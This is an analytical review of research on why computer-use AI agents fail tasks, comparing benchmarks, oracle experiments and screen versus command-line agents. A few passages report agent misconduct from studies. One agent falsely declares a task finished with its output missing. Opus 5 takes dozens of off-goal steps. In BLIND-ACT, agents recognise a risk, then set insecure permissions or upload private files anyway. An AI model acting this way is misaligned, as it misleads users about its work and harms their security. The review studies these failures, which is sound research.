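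Missed subgoals cluster strongly in particular tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 86.7% of subgoals. If it had missed them independently of one another, it would have completed all 9.2 in an average task only 27% of the time, but it actually did so 77.7% of the time. Nearly all its missed subgoals were in the 22.3% of tasks it failed, where it missed roughly 60% of them. This is what one would expect when each subgoal depends on the one before. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals (93.1%) but slightly fewer whole tasks, and it missed only about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed.

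### The actions that still fail

For each kind of action, Wang and colleagues give the share of steps that advanced a possible subgoal.

| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
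| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

Dragging or moving the pointer was the weakest of these actions for every model in the table, though it can improve quickly. Opus 4.7 made progress on 41.0% of such steps, and its successor, Opus 4.8, on 74.3%. The category includes plain pointer movements, which may only prepare for another action, so a low rate doesn't reflect failed drags alone.

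A step without progress isn't always an error either, since the agent may be waiting for a page to load or checking its work. An agent that did lasting damage in 10% of its steps could not have completed 77.7% of tasks at 67 steps each. The judge was also much worse at labelling progress than completion. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 74.7 for progress, while a second human scored 94.1. Large gaps between kinds of action are therefore more trustworthy than small gaps between models.

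Wang and colleagues found that Opus 5 sometimes took actions unrelated to its goal. In one run it completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on unrelated actions along the way. A verifier that checked only the final state would have missed this. They say this behaviour happens occasionally, but they don't report how often, or how often agents keep going after they have finished.

Agents differ in how long they persist with a subgoal that can't be done, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.8 for Sonnet 5. Persisting can help, because an option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened submenu.

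The strongest models now rarely misclick, as their ScreenSpot-Pro scores would suggest, and Wang and colleagues say that Claude and GPT-5.6 seldom make basic misclicks. Models still have trouble with dragging and exact values, and they still drop requirements and fail to check results. It is less clear whether mode errors remain a problem, because neither OSWorld 2.0 nor OSWorld-Pro counts them. OSWorld 2.0 has a category for hidden state, but it mostly covers facts about the task, such as an employee's details, rather than whether a program is in the right mode for the next key press.

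### Keeping the task's state outside the agent's history

An agent that forgets requirements might do better if another program kept track of them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, which the same model can play:

- **The manager** keeps a list of requirements, files produced and facts discovered. It can't see or touch the computer, and it decides on the next subtask.
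- **The executor** carries out that one subtask, starting with a fresh history.
- **The auditor** inspects the result without changing it and reports what is done and what is missing.

The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it, regardless of what the executor reports. StateAct's separate checker is similar but runs only when the agent tries to finish, while the auditor runs after every subtask. Auditing should raise the formula's r, the share of errors repaired, and catch errors before later subtasks build on them.

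The best evidence comes from WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with a command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of the tasks in Claude Code, an ordinary agent harness, and 80.7% when Claude Code ran under the manager and auditor. The supervised setup used 2.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

In one WeaveBench task, a dialog didn't respond in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The ordinary agent recognised this but kept going back to the dialog for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager's record included the failed dialog, so later executors collected the missing evidence by other means. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. In another task, the ordinary agent changed a document's headings by editing the file's code and stopped once they looked right. The task required applying the styles through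 LibreOffice, so the agent scored 0. The new harness scored 0.89.

The gains on OSWorld 2.0 are less certain. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks (8.3%), up from three (2.8%) in the benchmark's own run. In that earlier run the model took one action at a time, while the new harness could also send subtasks to a command-line executor. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the record from that of the different interface. The new run also used 3.6 times as many output tokens.

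Claude Opus 4.7's score on a smaller set of OSWorld 2.0 tasks rose from 20.6% to 35.3% in the results table, and from 20.0% to 34.3% in the abstract. Both pairs fit a rise from seven tasks to twelve, out of 34 in the table and 35 in the abstract. A gain of five tasks is encouraging for a strong model, but small.

In graphical software, the history is sometimes the only record of what is on the clipboard or which sheet was active before, so an executor that starts afresh has this information only if somebody wrote it down. Ma, Huang and colleagues also point out that auditing can't supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, the auditor can report that a part has the wrong dimensions, but the executor still has to be able to read the drawing to correct them.

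## Experiments that supply the plan, the click or a command line

If an agent is given an oracle, such as the right plan or click target, and still fails most of the tasks it failed before, its main problem was something else.

But the result of such a test also depends on how well the agent does the parts the researchers didn't supply. Suppose an agent chooses the right steps for a task with probability p and, independently, clicks accurately throughout it with probability c. It then completes a share pc of its tasks. With a perfect plan it would complete a share c, and with perfect clicks a share p.

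| Agent | No help | Given the plan | Given the clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plan in 50% of tasks, accurate clicks in 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Right plan in 50% of tasks, accurate clicks in 90% | 45% | 90% | 50% |

The two agents plan equally well, but the experiment would show clicking to be the bottleneck for one and planning for the other. So a finding that is correct for a 2024 model can be wrong for a 2026 model. The help must also come in a form the agent can use, and DocOS's oracle documents may have added so little partly because they did not.

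### Supplying the click

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with SeeAct, a web agent built on OpenAI's image-reading model GPT-4V. At each step, the model looked at the page and described its next action in words, such as clicking the button labelled "Find Your Truck". In the best automatic version, GPT-4V then matched the description to an element on the page by choosing from a list of candidates. In the oracle version, a person did the matching. The person didn't correct bad decisions, so the oracle version removed pointing errors but left planning errors in place.

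On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 37.8% when it picked the elements itself and 51.1% when people picked them. GPT-4, which worked from the page's code without images, completed 13.3%. With people picking, SeeAct completed 12 more tasks, about a fifth of the 56 it had failed. The other 44 still failed, so the condition in the paper's title, "if grounded", was enough for only about half of the tasks.

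The gap looked larger when Zheng and colleagues scored single steps against recorded demonstrations. The model got 33% to 42% of steps right with automatic matching and 62% to 65% with human matching. But this scoring counts any departure from the recorded route as an error. Scored this way, SeeAct completed only 13.3% of whole tasks even with human matching, compared with 51.1% on live sites, where any valid route counted.

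Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, varied planning and pointing separately on tasks in single applications. GPT-4o hit 2.9% of the targets in their pointing test, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 64.3%. The table shows the share of tasks completed within 50 steps by each model alone and by the pair, with GPT-4o planning and UI-TARS pointing.

| Platform | GPT-4o alone | UI-TARS alone | GPT-4o plans, UI-TARS points |
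|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3.5% | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| macOS | 2.9% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Linux | 11.6% | 29.8% | 22.9% |
| Android | 21.6% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Web | 3.2% | 14.2% | 25.8% |
| All | 9.35% | 23.02% | 26.60% |

Giving GPT-4o a better pointing model added 17.25 points, while giving UI-TARS a different planner added 3.58. Wang and colleagues conclude that pointing is the main bottleneck.

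The comparison is lopsided, though, because changing the pointing model raised accuracy from almost nothing to 64%, while the team has no similar measure of how much better GPT-4o plans than UI-TARS. The small average also combines large effects in opposite directions. GPT-4o's planning raised scores by more than ten points on Windows, Android and the web but lowered them by seven on Linux. Planning clearly mattered in this test, but GPT-4o wasn't consistently the better planner.

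Even the best pair completed only 27% of the tasks, and its rate fell to 8.8% on tasks that span several applications. The team attributes most of that drop to weak memory and missing actions. Some agents, for example, had no way to switch browser tabs.

Both experiments used general models that could hardly point. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) argues that separate pointing models are no longer needed because the planning model now writes accurate coordinates itself. The change is recent, since GPT-5.1 still did far better on Bu and colleagues' recovery tasks with a separate pointing model. But GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so a person choosing its click targets would probably add little on an ordinary screen. In the formula, c is now close to 1. Agent S2's failed runs already contained more planning errors than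 pointing errors in 2025, which fits this account.

### Supplying the procedure

*GUI vs. CLI* (June 2026) provides the clearest test of supplied procedures on a strong model. It compares agents that work through the screen with agents that work through commands, using 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including Audacity, FreeCAD and LibreOffice. Each instruction describes only the outcome.

For 176 tasks that depend mainly on working through menus and dialogs, the researchers also wrote out the procedure. One task is to create three audio tracks in Audacity called Drums, Bass and Synth. The longer version of the instruction includes the menu path (Tracks > Add New > Mono Track), a note that an empty track will appear at the bottom of the list, two ways to rename a track, and a final step of saving with Ctrl+S. GPT-5.4 attempted both versions with the same starting state and verifier.

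| | Outcome only | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Average share of the verifier's checks passed | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Average time per task | 397 seconds | 315 seconds |

The numbers of completed tasks differ by only one, 105 against 106, but the time saved suggests that the agent did use the procedures. GPT-5.4 could probably find most of the routes by looking around, and the written steps saved it from having to search.

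The standard error of the difference could be about five points, so a true gain of several points could have gone undetected. But if most of the 71 failures had come from not knowing which steps to take, the gain should have been 20 points or more, which is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

The researchers also read 80 randomly chosen failures of GPT-5.4 from the whole benchmark and gave each one a main cause. They attributed 61.3% to workflow execution, such as doing operations in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon, and 38.7% to navigation and control discovery, such as not finding a hidden setting. They warn that the two often mix, because an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the workflow, or fail to finish the workflow because it can't find a control. The percentages are therefore a rough summary.

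Their definitions also make the split a poor measure of missing knowledge. The workflow category includes agents that "cannot infer the correct step-by-step workflow", which a written procedure ought to fix. Neither category is reserved for misclicks, so the split doesn't measure how common those were. The researchers also moved every failure to check the result into whichever of the two categories it accompanied. In one such run, the agent created a label track in Audacity with three correctly timed labels, opened an export dialog and declared that it had finished, although the text file it was supposed to export did not exist.

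Supplied procedures have helped other agents much more. *IntentCUA* (2026) describes a system that reuses records of how users did earlier tasks. A basic agent completed 22.73% of tasks, and retrieving relevant records added 23.7 points. The basic agent was much weaker than GPT-5.4, so it had more to learn about which steps to take. A record of a user's actions may also help more than a written procedure, since it includes every click.

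Extra text can change an agent's behaviour even if it contains nothing useful, so a careful test also needs a placebo. *GUI vs. CLI* had none, but *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared a real plan with a sham one on retail tasks. The real plan raised success by 7.17 points across four models. These agents called tools through text, so the result shows that a plan can help an agent that doesn't have to find or click anything on a screen.

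### Removing the screen

A command-line agent works without pointing, menus or dialogs. In *GUI vs. CLI*, these agents changed files through CLI-Anything, a collection of commands that covers the operations of ordinary applications. Their prompts prohibited editing the files directly, and the screen agents' prompts prohibited opening a terminal. Both groups had the same tasks, starting states and verifiers.

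All three models that the researchers tested with both a command line and a screen did much worse with the command line, which suggests that operating the screen was not the main obstacle.

| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | Not tested | 69.3% |

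Much of the shortfall came from missing commands. The researchers listed every kind of check the verifiers could make and found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of them. They then had GPT-5.5 read the verifiers' code, add or repair commands until every check could pass, and update the instructions that explain the commands. When GPT-5.5 attempted the tasks again, it completed 69.3%.

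The researchers call the 69.3% an upper bound because the repairs relied on knowing what the tests would inspect. It is an estimate of how well GPT-5.5 could do if its commands covered everything. A command-line agent in ordinary use would probably do worse, since developers don't know in advance what users will need, and a new task might require an operation that nobody repaired. The figure isn't a strict ceiling for each kind of task, because success fell after the repairs from 64.1% to 56.4% on documents and from 47.2% to 41.7% on spreadsheets. These drops are probably due to chance, since the groups have only 39 and 36 tasks.

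Even with the repaired commands, which covered every operation, a strong model failed 135 of the 440 tasks. None of those failures can be due to a missed click or an overlooked menu. The count can't simply be subtracted from GPT-5.4's 180 failures on the screen, because the models differ.

Some errors with the original commands closely resemble the failures of screen agents. In one grounding failure that involved no screen, an agent asked to set Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float changed a plausible entry in the configuration file, but Audacity keeps the real preference under a different name.

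A graphical interface also sets some values that a command-line agent has to supply itself. In a FreeCAD task, the user wanted a new sphere with the label "Planet". When someone adds a sphere through the interface, FreeCAD gives the object the internal name "Sphere", and the person only has to type the label. The command-line agent had to supply both and used "Planet" for the internal name, so the verifier couldn't find the object.

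Commands do better when a task has many similar parts. One task was to draw a microservices diagram in draw.io with four named pages and a set of labelled shapes. Every command-line agent completed it, and every screen agent failed. In the runs the researchers describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a similar pattern on phones. On 45 tasks chosen to suit the command line, the command-line agents averaged 10.7 steps and the screen agents 18.6, and no screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that spanned several apps. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these results show how the two compare where commands help most.

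The interface matters less when the graphical and text versions of a program offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck built both versions of software for four tasks, such as navigating a 3D building and marking objects in a video, and ran the same Gemini Flash models on each. Scores with the graphical version ranged from 4.0 points lower to 1.4 points higher than with the text version. They designed the software for these tasks, so it probably had few of the hidden menus and modes that make commercial programs difficult. The result suggests that having to click lowers a recent model's score only slightly when the controls are visible.

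### Two studies of planning

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) analyse web agents as planners in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, but their evidence suggests that planning is not the main cause of failure. They gave agents human plans for 104 tasks on live websites, one subgoal at a time. With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. They call low-level execution the "dominant bottleneck".

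The agents often carried on after actions that had no effect. For GPT-5-nano, 34.2% of all actions left the page unchanged, and repeating the same action more than three times accounted for 10.4% of the failures. When the model wrote out each action and its target freely, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist. Having it choose from a numbered list of valid actions cut that share to 2.0%. But the model still had to work out which action was right, and when it was unsure it tended to choose arbitrarily.

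All three models are small and cheap, and they receive each page as text rather than as a screenshot. The same language model, GPT-5-nano, also judged whether the agents had succeeded. The study is therefore good evidence that a correct plan isn't enough for a weak agent, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of a frontier model that works from screenshots.

By contrast, in *VideoGUI*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) blame planning. They tested models at three levels on tasks from instructional videos for programs such as PowerPoint, Photoshop and Premiere Pro. GPT-4o scored 17.1 out of 100 for dividing a task into milestones, 53.5 for turning a milestone into steps, and 47.6 for carrying out single actions.

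The low milestone score of 17.1 reflects an unusual test. The model saw only a picture or clip of the finished effect and had to work out how it was made. When Lin and colleagues described the goal in words, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.86 to 2.68 out of 5, or about 54 on the 100-point scale. Its planning was then about as good as its work at the next level down. The original score mostly measures how well a model can reverse-engineer a visual effect, a skill it doesn't need when a user types an instruction.

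Lin and colleagues also supplied human plans to an agent built on GPT-4o. On short PowerPoint subtasks, success rose from 20% to 50%. On full PowerPoint tasks, success was zero with no plan, with human milestones, and with human milestones and steps. This isn't surprising, because the benchmark has only eight full PowerPoint tasks and they average 47.6 actions. An agent that got 95% of its actions right would complete about 9% of such tasks, which is fewer than one of the eight on average. When people ranked the unfinished results, the agent with the most human planning came closest to the target.

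GPT-4o planned and clicked poorly in these programs, and help with either could improve its work. Two years later, written procedures didn't help GPT-5.4 nearly as much. It may already have learned more of the procedures, but PowerPoint animations and Audacity tracks are too different for a direct comparison of the two experiments.

### When reasoning and action part ways

The experiments with supplied plans assume that an agent with the right idea will try to act on it. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports runs in which an agent had the right idea but didn't try to act on it. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks that should make an agent hesitate because the request is contradictory, leaves out something important, or becomes harmful in context.

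One user wanted to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets anyone on the computer read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose prompt told it to consider safety and context, wrote that 777 was insecure and that 700, which limits access to the owner, would be safer. It then typed the command with 777. In another run, an agent recognised the risk of uploading private files to a public space but uploaded them anyway. Shayegani and colleagues call this a thought–action disconnect.

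The permissions example is less clear than its label suggests. The model also wrote that running the command was the next step if the user still wanted 777, then ran it without waiting for an answer. It may have been obeying the user's literal request rather than losing track of its own reasoning. The researchers have a separate label, request-primacy, for agents that justify a bad action by saying the user asked for it, but the two behaviors are hard to tell apart. They don't report how often either happens, so the examples show only that such runs occur.

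Even a few such runs matter for studies that infer an agent's intention from its written reasoning. For example, Choi and colleagues' judge could call a failure a pointing error only if the reasoning named the correct target. That method works when the reasoning and the action have the same aim, but a judge can't always tell whether they do.

BLIND-ACT also measures a kind of grounding gap, but for undesirable actions. Averaged over nine models, agents set out to do the undesirable action in 80.8% of the tasks but finished it in only 41.3%. For Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model, the figures were 88.8% and 17.7%. The small models looked safer because they couldn't carry out what they decided to do. Some of the tasks are impossible, which widens the gap, but in tasks where only the context made the request harmful, the averages were still 81.1% and 52.5%.

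### Whether stating the steps shows understanding

To describe these agents as understanding an instruction but failing to carry it out, one has to assume that an agent that can state the right steps has understood. Classical planning theory makes it possible to examine that assumption. Each action a has a precondition, written pre(a), which must hold before the action can work. A plan a₁, …, aₙ reaches the goal G from the starting state s₀ if

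pre(aᵢ) holds in sᵢ₋₁ for every step i, where sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and G holds in sₙ.

A list of steps gives only the actions. It omits the preconditions and the states that should follow, which an agent needs to notice that a step has failed.

An agent could recite the steps for bevelling an edge in Blender without knowing that they require Edit Mode or that the bevel's settings should appear after Ctrl+B. In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models have this kind of partial knowledge. The benchmark's 3,483 questions cover 292 applications, and red boxes or dots mark the relevant controls so the models don't have to locate them. Some questions are about what a control does, and others are about whether it is enabled or selected, what a click would change, or whether a task is complete. The models generally knew what individual controls were for, but were weaker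 at tracking the program's state, predicting the effects of actions, and judging whether a task was finished.

Preconditions can also make a correct step unnecessary. *WorldGUI* (2025) gives the example of a Word tutorial that tells the user to click the Layout tab when that tab is already open. The extra click is harmless in Word, but an unnecessary press of Tab in Blender takes the agent out of the mode it needs. An agent has to know the purpose of each step, as well as the order, to recognize which steps it can skip.

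There is a good case that the agent still understood the instruction, because understanding what somebody wants is different from knowing how a program works. A person can ask for a bevelled edge, and understand the request, without ever having heard of Edit Mode. In SeeAct, people who only identified the elements that GPT-4V had described completed about half of the tasks, which shows that a model's descriptions can contain enough information for somebody else to act on. GPT-5.4 seems to have known most of the procedures in *GUI vs. CLI* already, since reading them made it faster but not more successful.

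If understanding a procedure includes knowing when each step applies and what it should do, many agents that can state the steps have not understood the procedure. Their failures would then be partly failures of knowledge, even though they look like failures of execution. The people who helped SeeAct may also have filled gaps in its descriptions with their own knowledge of how websites work, which would make the descriptions seem more complete than they were.

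The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice. If agents lack knowledge of preconditions, better documentation could supply it. Fu and colleagues' results give this some support, since short notes on how each scientific application behaves helped GPT-5.5 more than the official tutorials did. Aghzal and colleagues found something similar with PDDL, a planning language that requires the planner to specify the preconditions and effects of its steps. Plans in PDDL had about half as many superfluous steps as plans in ordinary English (15.4% against 29.4%) and worked almost as well as human plans. The PDDL plans were also shorter, however, which may have helped as much as the preconditions.

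The Audacity procedure in *GUI vs. CLI* is evidence against this. It mentioned a sign of success, the empty track that appears at the bottom of the list, yet procedures of this kind helped GPT-5.4 complete only one more task. An agent told what to look for may still fail to check for it or recognise it.

None of these experiments gave a screen-reading agent the same task with bare steps, with steps plus their preconditions and signs of success, and with a correct statement of the program's current mode and selection. That comparison would help show why agents fail. An agent that improved when given the preconditions and signs of success would have been missing knowledge, while one that improved only when told the current state would have been misreading the screen. If neither helped, the most likely remaining causes would be imprecise actions or a failure to use what the agent knows.
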